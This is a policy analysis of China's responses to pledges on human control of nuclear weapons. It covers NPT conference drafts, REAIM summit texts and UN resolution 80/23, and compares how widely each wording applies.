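# China and multilateral statements on human control of nuclear weapons

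## What a pledge of human control covers, and who makes it

Since 2022, several groups of states have declared in writing that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), must keep control of nuclear weapons. China affirmed one such sentence with the United States in November 2024, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) repeated it in April 2026 in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. But China has stayed out of most of the multilateral texts that carry a similar message, and has said little publicly about why. Differences in what the texts cover may be part of the reason. None of them would legally bind China, so a legal burden cannot explain its absence.

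### The treaty, the five and the command system

Much of this diplomacy takes place around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 members, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still legally disputed. Most members renounced nuclear weapons. Five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) kept them and undertook to pursue disarmament. Diplomats call these five the nuclear-weapon states, the P5 or the N5. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states. Members meet at a review conference, normally every five years, and try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single objection can block it.

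Control of a nuclear weapon depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links that warn of attack, support a decision and carry an order to the forces. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, include situational awareness, planning and force management among the functions of NC3. They use "AI" in this setting to mean systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to older programs that follow fixed rules.

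A government that endorses a non-binding text makes a political commitment that other states can quote back to it. No parliament has to ratify the text, no court can hear a complaint about a breach, and the government can change its mind later. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. RSIS (2025) argued that the text from the 2024 summit signals agreement on many issues and that such summits may entrench norms where a treaty is out of reach.

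Much the same holds for resolutions such as UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). None of the five nuclear-weapon states voted for it. Mennesson and Harjani infer that these states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. Their inference rests on the votes, but it is plausible because governments seldom oppose a text they think will have no effect.

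A binding rule has been proposed but not adopted. The REAIM summits' expert commission called for a legal instrument to keep "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons" under human control, and the UN's disarmament office drew attention to that call (UNODA, 2025).

### Two wordings

These texts repeat two wordings, one broad and one narrow. The broad wording dates from July 2022, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) set out their own policy to the other NPT members in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. REAIM (2024) adopted it in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the Seoul summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two presidents agreed on the narrow wording.

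| | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|
| What humans keep | "human control and involvement" | "human control" |
| Over what | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Form of the pledge | 2022: "we will maintain"; Seoul: "especially crucial to maintain" | "affirmed the need to maintain" |

The statements also differ in how firmly they commit the states that made them. In 2022 the three governments promised to maintain human control themselves and described this as long-standing policy. The Seoul text repeated their phrase but called human control "crucial" without saying which states must maintain it, which let countries without nuclear weapons endorse it. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control, which, read strictly, is weaker than a promise, although a leader who affirmed the need and then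 ignored it would have to explain why.

Neither formula mentions AI. The Biden–Xi sentence appears in a passage about AI, but a simple automatic trigger without machine learning would violate the pledge just as a neural network would. Read literally, the broad wording covers what comes before and after the decision, but not the decision itself. The drafters evidently assumed that a human leader would make any "sovereign" decision.

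Most nuclear-armed states have by now adopted some version of the principle. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, has statements from all five nuclear-weapon states and from India and Pakistan, and none from Israel or North Korea. They vary a good deal:

- The United States told NPT members in 2026 that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or to end nuclear use. That is the broad wording with an addition, since the 2022 paper has nothing specific on ending a nuclear exchange.
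- The United Kingdom promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, a formula that leaves plenty of room for AI below the political level.
- Russia reported in 2026 that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs.
- India stated in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control, which is close to the narrow wording.
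- China, in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, wrote that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. On its face this reaches further than the narrow wording, but the word "relevant" is as open as the word "critical".

So China accepts the principle of human control, which is the easy part of the issue. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, though they have yet to renounce one formally. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, sees harder questions earlier in the process, in how systems gather crucial information and present it to leaders.

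### From warning to launch

Suppose a nuclear-armed state's early-warning satellite detects several bright heat sources over an adversary's missile fields. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents. For the leader to have the option of launch on warning, meaning firing after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands, every step up to the launch has to fit within that half hour.

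At the sensor stage, software separates rocket plumes from sunlight on clouds and raises an alert. The narrow wording does not require a person at this stage, but the broad wording might, because detection clearly informs the decision. However, no person can examine raw infrared data as fast as it arrives, and a government could reasonably argue that the software is only an aid and that the first critical action comes when someone judges what the alert means.

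**Warning assessment** means judging whether a reported attack is real. An AI model could compare the alert with radar tracks, intelligence reports and past launches, and return a probability. Few actions seem more critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, so a state that has adopted the broad wording ought to have a person make this judgment, or at least review it. Under the narrow wording, a state could leave the assessment to the model and give the leader the result. It would not need a person in the role of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in September 1983 correctly judged a satellite alarm of incoming American missiles to be false.

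The broad wording might keep a person involved only as a formality. Mennesson and Harjani point out that training data for such models is scarce, that a system may do well in simulations but struggle in real operations, and that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on output that looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. An officer with ninety seconds to confirm a figure of 97 per cent is certainly involved, but the text leaves open whether that officer controls anything.

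**Options for the leader.** Planning software may draw up possible responses, estimate their consequences and rank them. The narrow wording again requires no human at this step, because a leader who picks from a list written by software still makes the decision. The broad wording requires people to have some part in preparing the list, because the options inform the decision. It is unclear how large that part must be, since "involvement" would cover anything from writing the options to reading them aloud.

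**Decision.** This is the only point on which the two wordings have the same requirement: a person must decide. The narrow wording says so expressly, and the broad one implies it. But a leader could sign a standing order months in advance to fire if the sensors report more than a certain number of warheads. Because a human made that decision, the government's lawyers could claim that a fully automatic launch honours the narrow wording. Most people would call this an evasion, but neither wording specifies when the human must decide or how much that person must know at the time. The three governments came nearest to doing so in a separate item of their 2022 paper, on procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to declare that AI-enabled command systems "will not autonomously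 initiate decisions" on nuclear use, but a determined lawyer could probably argue that the standing order is consistent with that phrase too.

**Transmission of the order.** At this step, staff or machines authenticate the order, encode it and send it to silos, submarines and aircraft. The narrow wording does not cover this step, so an automatic relay would comply as long as a human made the decision it transmits. The broad wording does cover it, through the word "executing". The US Congress has been more specific about US forces. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions. China's foreign ministry describes a "highly centralized" command that ensures the strictest execution of orders from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military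 body, but does not specify which steps people perform.

At launch, a crew checks the codes and fires. They are the last people who could notice that something is wrong with the order. The broad wording would keep the crew, or at least someone, in that role, while the narrow wording would allow a launcher that fires automatically when it receives a valid code. After lift-off a ballistic missile steers itself to the target, and nobody treats that as a breach of human control. "All actions critical to executing" therefore cannot mean every action that affects the result, and each government has to decide which actions it covers.

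The governments that adopted these formulas did not define "control", "involvement" or "critical". Since 2012 the US Department of Defense has counted a human as "in the loop" when a weapon requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it first. Both terms describe the moment of firing, so they are of little use for describing the role of an officer who reads the warning screen. Russia has objected to phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

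A state can read "critical" so strictly that the broad wording covers little more than the narrow wording. Whether a state endorses or declines the broad wording is therefore weak evidence of whether it keeps people at every step or intends to remove them.

### Why nobody outside can check

Nuclear arms control has mostly relied on counting large objects, such as silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see and inspectors can visit. By contrast, software and procedures inside closed rooms implement a rule that an officer must confirm a warning, so satellites cannot show whether a command post has that rule. An inspector inside would see only that day's arrangement, which technicians could change the same night.

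No state is likely to let an outside inspector check whether people really control the process. The inspector would need to know what the sensors can detect, how long confirmation takes and which routes orders take, and an attacker who wanted to blind or cut off the system would need the same facts. Mennesson and Harjani describe nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as isolated and opaque by design, and the nuclear-weapon states as consistently reluctant to disclose any details about them.

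In its 2026 report, China's foreign ministry holds that transparency must be voluntary, that disclosing sensitive information can harm security, and that states should not develop verification measures apart from specific treaties. There is no treaty on human control, so on that view there is nothing yet to verify. The General Assembly asked all five states to inform relevant forums only "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security".

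The narrow wording is, if anything, harder to check than the broader one. Warning centres operate every day, and a government could in principle describe how it staffs them and take questions, but others could observe human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons only when a leader had to decide.

### The texts from 2022 to 2026

China's responses are easier to establish than its reasons. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the outcome. Mennesson and Harjani report that it abstained on resolution 80/23. China is also not listed as an endorser in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), though the text REAIM produced there has no clause on nuclear weapons.

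According to the United Nations, the first draft at the 2026 NPT review conference included language on human control, but it was gone by the fourth revision. InDepthNews (2026) named Russia as the only state to have opposed the passage on AI in nuclear command. The most recent appeal for human control came from members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

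| Date | Text and forum | Wording | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France–UK–US working paper, NPT review conference | Broad | Not a co-author |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, REAIM summit, Seoul | Broad | Attended, did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting | Narrow | Affirmed |
| December 2025 | General Assembly resolution 80/23 | "Human control and oversight" over NC3 | Abstained |
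| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, REAIM summit, A Coruña | No nuclear clause | Did not endorse |
| April 2026 | China's national report to the NPT review conference | Narrow | China's own text |
| May 2026 | Draft final document, NPT review conference | Human control in initial draft, dropped by the fourth revision | No objection reported |
| December 2026 | Declaration, nuclear ban treaty review conference | Human control of nuclear weapons | Stayed away |

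## The NPT review conferences of 2022 and 2026

### One sentence in a three-page paper

France, the United Kingdom and the United States dated their working paper 29 July 2022, three days before the tenth NPT review conference opened in New York. The pledge of human control is one sentence in a three-page paper. It is the seventh of nine items on risk reduction, between a promise to keep weapons safe from accidents and an offer to improve secure communication lines among the capitals of the five nuclear-weapon states. A government could not co-sponsor the pledge without co-sponsoring the rest of the paper, parts of which were hard for China to accept.

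In the opening paragraph, France, the United Kingdom and the United States condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and told it to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". China has avoided condemning the invasion and would have been very unlikely to do so in a nuclear policy paper written with three NATO governments.

The three also asked "all relevant states" to join them in a voluntary moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium used in warheads. China is the only one of the five that has never declared such a moratorium. The other four lose little by observing one because they have stocks left over from the Cold War, whereas a state with a smaller, growing arsenal would be making a real concession. The three also committed to being open about their nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets,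 including their modernisation plans, and encouraged other states to do the same. China holds that transparency must be voluntary.

The paragraph on doctrine contains a less obvious obstacle for China. The three governments wrote that states should consider using nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances of self-defence", which leaves room to use them first. China has promised never to do that, so it would have been endorsing a looser rule than its own.

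China would have had no objection to other parts of the paper. The three states reaffirmed the January 2022 statement, in which all five nuclear-weapon states agreed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), as does China, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

The paper does not invite China to co-sponsor it. It does offer, without naming any state, to work with others on elements of risk reduction "that the Review Conference could endorse". If diplomats from the three countries approached China privately beforehand, the text does not mention it. But China could have adopted the sentence on human control without the rest, since any NPT member may submit its own working paper. China's absence from the list of authors is therefore good evidence that it did not want this particular package,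 which is unsurprising, but poor evidence of what it thought about human control.

### The 2022 draft and the American request of 2024

The president's last draft of the 2022 final document, the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), was much vaguer about technology than the three governments were. Its first 48 paragraphs, which mostly concern non-proliferation, inspections of civilian nuclear material and nuclear security, contain nothing on AI or human control. On emerging technologies, the draft offered steps to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities", wording that does not address who decides on nuclear use. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, a King's College London report, points out that the draft did not elaborate on how states should do this.

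The conference did not adopt even that, for reasons unrelated to AI. Russia objected to the references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). In one passage, the conference would have expressed grave concern at the "loss of control by the competent Ukrainian authorities" over such sites.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, publicly called on China and Russia to match the commitment to human control that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had made. Because he asked for a statement on this subject alone, most of the obstacles in the 2022 paper no longer applied. China could have agreed without criticising Russia, publishing budgets or halting the production of fissile material.

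Six months later Xi joined Biden in affirming the need for human control, but only in the narrow wording, so China did part of what Dean had called for. It is not known whether his call influenced the decision. The timing is consistent with that, but many other explanations are possible.

### Opening positions in 2026

The eleventh review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, again in New York. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided. Early on, the British delegate read the committee on disarmament a joint statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the three countries repeated the broad wording and added that governments should never delegate "the ultimate decision to employ nuclear weapons" to artificial intelligence.

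Unlike the 2022 sentence, the addition names AI and covers the decision to use nuclear weapons itself. It also brings the three states closer to China's position, because Xi had affirmed human control over that decision.

As in 2022, though, the pledge came with proposals that China disliked. In the same statement, the three pressed all five nuclear-weapon states to enter multilateral talks on strategic stability, notify each other of missile launches and improve the monitoring of nuclear tests. China had already turned down the talks. Flatoff and Kimball report that on 29 April Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, described them as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said that "China has no interest in them".

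States without nuclear weapons also raised AI. Costa Rica's delegate told the committee that AI in nuclear command, control and communications shortens the time for decisions and weakens human oversight. The delegate argued that human control over nuclear use is already a legal obligation, because humanitarian law requires people to make such choices. No nuclear-weapon state has accepted such an obligation, and the three Western powers and China have presented human control as their own policy.

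On 30 April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), which sets out 25 elements that China wanted in the final document. None of them mentions AI or human control, although the first nine concern disarmament and the prevention of nuclear war, where a sentence on either would have fitted easily. Those nine include a no-first-use treaty, deeper cuts by the countries with the largest arsenals and an end to missile defences that China considers destabilising. Later elements cover Japan's stocks of nuclear material, the discharge of water from the Fukushima power plant and the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The ministry also named seven of its earlier working papers that it wanted delegates to discuss. One of them is on reducing nuclear risks, but none has AI in its title.

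The omission was probably deliberate. China's national report to the same conference cites the Biden–Xi sentence, so the ministry had suitable wording but did not ask the conference to adopt it. Most of the 25 elements are demands on other countries, which might explain why China left out something it already accepted. But the first element includes the line that nuclear war cannot be won, which all five nuclear-weapon states accept, so China was willing to use the list to restate common ground. Human control therefore seems to have been a low priority for China at this conference, though the list is not evidence that China opposed it.

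### Five drafts in sixteen days

Viet circulated his first draft on 6 May, ten days into the conference, to leave more time for negotiation. The passages on human control and AI changed over the next four versions as follows.

| Draft | Date | Human control | AI and emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Not enough on AI in NC3, according to several states |
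| Rev. 1 | 13 May | No change reported | Adds risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev. 2 | By 18 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Seeks to reduce risks from AI |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Removed | One general reference to "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| CRP.4 (final draft) | 22 May | Absent | No language on AI |

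The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported the sentence in the zero draft, but several wanted the text to go further and require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure that humans always keep effective control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The request matters because human control over weapons differs from human control over decisions to use them. A government can claim the first if it has guards, locks and a chain of custody, whatever software its leaders consult. Xi had already affirmed the second with Biden, so the stronger version would have committed China to little that it had not already accepted. But it would have made the sentence an obligation on all five nuclear-weapon states, in a document that almost every government could cite at the next review.

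The states that wanted more on AI got some of it in Rev. 1. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* records that Viet's team added a reference to AI risks to paragraph 60. Viet told delegates that the new text was "our best chance for consensus". He kept the passage on human control in Rev. 2, which grew to 93 operative paragraphs (the numbered paragraphs in which the conference takes positions or makes requests).

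He then cut the document in half. Rev. 3 had 45 operative paragraphs and did not mention human control. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy 2026), a comparison of the two versions published the same day, lists what else he removed. In Rev. 2 the conference urged the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as keeping weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and exchanging notifications and data. In Rev. 3 it called on them to "explore voluntary measures" and added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures". Emerging technologies remained as one item in a longer list of possible topics for discussion.

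The sentence on human control was therefore deleted along with nearly everything specific on risk reduction, which makes its deletion harder to interpret. Someone may have objected to that sentence in particular, or Viet may have dropped it because he was removing a group of disputed commitments with two days left, or both. Elbahtimy expected the change to ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but did not name them.

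Viet issued the final draft, CRP.4, at midnight as the last day began. By then negotiators had removed all language on AI, according to *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026).

### Who wanted it out

The only account that names an opponent comes from Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, his report on the conference for InDepthNews, Rauf (2026) writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control, and insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". Rauf knew the text well, as he had compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph and sent the comparison to diplomats in Vienna, but he does not explain how he established that no other state objected.

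Russia accepted the principle itself, at least on paper. In its national report for the conference, it described the decisive role of human judgment in its nuclear affairs as "an immutable constant" (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). So a government can affirm human control in its own words and, in the same month, resist a collective text about it. A Chinese objection to the draft, if one were found, would likewise not show that China had gone back on what Xi affirmed.

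The available accounts record no Chinese objection to the new language on AI in paragraph 60 of Rev. 1. The Arms Control Association's report on the debate over Rev. 1 mentions three Chinese comments on the disarmament paragraphs, none of them about paragraph 60. China opposed a call to bring all five nuclear-weapon states into future arms control frameworks, signalled that it could accept changes to paragraph 59 on no-first-use, and asked for a "balanced approach" to negotiations on fissile material.

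Delegates debating Rev. 2 on the afternoon of 18 May did not reach the part of the draft on AI. The session's transcript, in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), covers nearly three and a half hours, in which they got no further than a group of paragraphs ending at number 14. At one point Viet reminded them that 85 more remained. China spoke twice. It wanted the conference to express concern about leaders who talk openly of acquiring nuclear weapons, and it complained that the passage on Iran ignored the causes of the crisis, including the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. It also said, as a sign of flexibility, that it would not insist on a paragraph calling for the withdrawal of nuclear weapons deployed abroad.

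Delegations could also negotiate outside public meetings. Viet invited written proposals, and after issuing Rev. 3 he ruled out another paragraph-by-paragraph reading but remained open to private consultations. A Chinese diplomat could have asked him privately to drop the sentence. Or China may have kept quiet because Russia was already objecting to it, and one objection is enough to block a text. China's silence should therefore be interpreted with caution, but it is not evidence of a hidden objection, because a state with no strong view would have behaved in the same way.

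Flatoff and Kimball write that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific commitments to reduce the role and number of their weapons. Rauf reports that Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors these meetings, thought the final draft read as though the nuclear-armed states had written it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had little apparent reason to fight a sentence on human control, since they had just repeated a more detailed one in committee. They may have been less keen on language about AI risks. But the five states' joint effort to remove commitments helps to explain why nobody with real influence defended the sentence once Russia opposed it.

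One phrase in Rev. 3 is close in meaning to a Chinese request. The ninth of China's 25 elements asked the conference to stress that "there are no universally applicable nuclear transparency or risk reduction measures". Three weeks later, the draft's passage on risk reduction included the clause that there are "no one-size-fits-all measures". China's request probably played a part in that wording.

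Russia held a similar view. A newsletter post on Russia's national report, *Messages from Moscow*, quotes Russia as rejecting "universally applicable templates" for transparency. China's wording matches the clause more closely because it also covers risk reduction, which the quoted Russian phrase does not. Still, a drafter looking for wording that both countries would accept could easily have written the clause without copying either.

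The same round of cuts also removed points China had asked for. China's elements included a call for the United States to consider Russia's offer to keep observing the limits of New START, the last treaty capping the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. Viet removed all references to that treaty from Rev. 3. China also wanted to end nuclear sharing, the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, but the final draft omitted the only paragraph on the subject, which had merely noted a discussion. If China had been steering the text, it would probably have protected these points first. It looks more as if Viet was removing whatever any of the five found hardest to accept, including the language on human control.

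### The dispute over Iran

The conference failed instead over a dispute about Iran. Paragraph 15 of the final draft contained the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the drafters had removed earlier language on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. China sympathized more with Iran on this point, as China's elements included concern about the American strikes, but accounts of the last day describe the deadlock as between Washington and Tehran.

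When the last day began, the paragraph was still in brackets, which usually mark text that has not been agreed. Viet could have put the text to the conference and forced any state that objected to reject it publicly. Instead, he withheld it and announced that the conference was "not in a position to achieve agreement" (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). He later told reporters that no single state had blocked consensus, because he had never asked for a decision. He called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the failure but said other sections had also caused difficulties. European states, Japan and South Korea were already unhappy that he had dropped paragraphs on the Zaporizhzhia plant and North Korea's nuclear programme, apparently to satisfy Russia.

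A deal on Iran would not have restored the pledge of human control, which had been dropped from the draft a day earlier, but it might have given other states a way to ask about the pledge. In Rev. 3, Viet had proposed a plenary session for each of the five nuclear-weapon states on its national report, with the UN's disarmament office collecting questions from other members in advance. If China repeated the Biden–Xi sentence in its next report, a delegate could have asked which steps in the chain of command it covers. The final draft weakened the proposal by moving the sessions to a "private plenary" and limiting them to the next review cycle, and even that version was lost when the conference collapsed on 22 May. Preparatory meetings resume in 2028, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

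## Military AI summits and United Nations votes

Governments have also discussed human control of nuclear weapons at broader meetings on military AI. China endorsed the text of the first REAIM summit but not the texts of the next two. At the UN General Assembly, it did not oppose the general resolutions on military AI, but it abstained on the resolution about nuclear command.

### The Hague and the American declaration

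The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About sixty governments, including China and the United States, endorsed its short Call to Action. They agreed that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with military AI, that armed forces should understand the limits of the systems they use, and that states should write national strategies on the subject.

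The Call to Action has no clause on nuclear weapons, so China's endorsement has no bearing on nuclear command. The endorsement does show that China was willing, at least once, to support a text that American allies had drafted outside the UN. Even so, China's representative at the summit, Tan Jian, urged countries to work through the UN.

At the same summit, the United States put forward the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its provision on nuclear weapons repeated the broad wording of the working paper that the United States had written with the United Kingdom and France seven months earlier, but presented it as advice to every state. The version that the State Department issued in November 2023, with a first group of endorsing governments, omitted this provision. The ten remaining measures covered matters such as legal reviews, testing,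 oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

American policy had not changed, since six months later Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to make the same nuclear pledge. Washington more likely cut the provision because most of the governments it hoped to recruit have no nuclear weapons. The provision gave those governments something to argue about without adding to their obligations.

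China endorsed neither version, probably because it did not want to endorse a declaration that the United States had written and was promoting among its partners. If the nuclear provision had been its only objection in February, it could have joined in November.

### The nuclear clause in Seoul

South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024), 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted the outcome, the Blueprint for Action. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. Russia had no say in the text because the organisers had excluded it over its invasion of Ukraine. Russia reportedly opposed similar language at the 2026 NPT review.

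The nuclear clause takes up half of one paragraph, and the other half is about preventing AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Under the clause, human "control and involvement" are "especially crucial" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. The text adds that this does not affect the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which presumably made it easier for governments that want to abolish the weapons to accept a sentence on managing them.

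Most of the Blueprint covers other topics, such as compliance with international law, human responsibility, testing, personnel training, and how states should continue discussing rules for military AI.

Some press reports turned this into a Chinese refusal to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons. GZERO Media did not go that far, but it described the Blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". It also quoted the clause without the words between "all actions" and "concerning nuclear weapons employment", which makes the clause seem to cover every action involving nuclear weapons rather than only critical ones.

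The clause allows AI to assist at any step as long as people stay involved and in control, so it does not ban anything. China declined a broad, non-binding text on military AI that included a sentence on nuclear weapons. Its refusal alone does not show whether it objected to that sentence.

When reporters asked about the Blueprint that week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had sent a delegation to the summit at the organisers' invitation and had explained its principles of AI governance. She referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had launched in October 2023, and said that China would remain open and constructive. She did not explain why China had not endorsed the Blueprint, and she did not mention nuclear weapons.

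According to GZERO Media's figures, about forty of the countries present did not adopt the Blueprint, so China's decision was not unusual. But China had endorsed the earlier text in The Hague, and the nuclear clause was the most conspicuous addition in Seoul, which makes it a plausible reason for China's decision. The Blueprint was also longer and went further into how states should develop rules in future, and either of those changes could have discouraged China.

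When Biden and Xi met two months later, they agreed that humans should decide on nuclear use. Unless China changed its mind very quickly, then, it was not opposed in September to every statement of that kind. It may well have objected to the words "informing and executing", which the two presidents left out.

### A Coruña without a nuclear clause

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Its outcome document, Pathways to Action, has no clause on nuclear weapons; only the Seoul document included one. Press reports counted endorsements from 35 of the 85 countries attending, a much smaller share than in Seoul. China again did not endorse the document, and this time neither did the United States.

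China's absence does not show that it wants software to launch its missiles. The United States was in the same position at A Coruña, and less than three months later it repeated its own pledge of human control at the NPT review conference.

The A Coruña summit also weakens the idea that the nuclear clause kept China from endorsing the Blueprint. The A Coruña text, like the one from The Hague, had no such clause, but China still did not endorse it. China may have lost interest in REAIM after 2023, or it may have had a different objection each time. After the United States declined, China also had little reason to worry about standing out. Three summits are too few to choose between these explanations, but they show that China does not always endorse summit texts on military AI that leave out nuclear weapons.

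### Mexico's resolution on nuclear command

UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes that the General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, and that governments had previously discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. REAIM was one of these groups.

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments about a resolution on AI in nuclear command. It submitted the draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, later joined as sponsors. None of the sixteen sponsors has nuclear weapons.

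The draft went first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. Mexico's delegate introduced it there on 30 October, stressing that it had no budgetary implications and set up no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The text that became resolution 80/23 has four operative paragraphs:

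- The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are gone, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", with or without AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this and put it into practice, and that rule out AI-enabled systems starting a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks these states to inform other governments voluntarily about what they have done.
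- It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums.
- It places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

"Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly uses, although the resolution is not binding.

The demand differs from both the broad and the narrow wording. It applies to the command systems themselves and has no word like "critical" to limit which parts count. Read literally, it requires at least as much as the broad wording and far more than Xi affirmed with Biden. The passage on systems that start a decision by themselves is closer to the narrow wording. A government that accepts only the narrow wording could therefore accept that passage but would have difficulty accepting the demand.

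Mexico tried to win the support of the nuclear-weapon states by quoting them. In the adopted preamble, the UN General Assembly takes note of what China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 and urges other states to make similar declarations. It then takes note of the British and French policy in the broad wording. That passage does not mention the United States, although it co-wrote the 2022 paper.

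The passage on China is also slightly stronger than the original. Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain" human control, whereas the Assembly recorded an affirmation "to maintain" it, which sounds more like a promise. The difference would be a minor reason to abstain, but China chooses its wording carefully and might have noticed it.

Mexico made concessions to win over the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of its original ambition, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). Switzerland, which also voted in favour, thought the consultations had improved the text but said that it took no account of what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about the follow-up.

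### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

China abstained throughout. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records that China abstained in committee on one paragraph of the preamble, the paragraph about the next session's agenda, and the text as a whole. RSIS also lists China among the abstainers in December.

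| State | Preamble paragraph on AI's technical flaws | Agenda paragraph | Whole text, committee | Whole text, Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | No | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | No |
| United States | No | No | No | No |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
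| Israel | No | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No | No |

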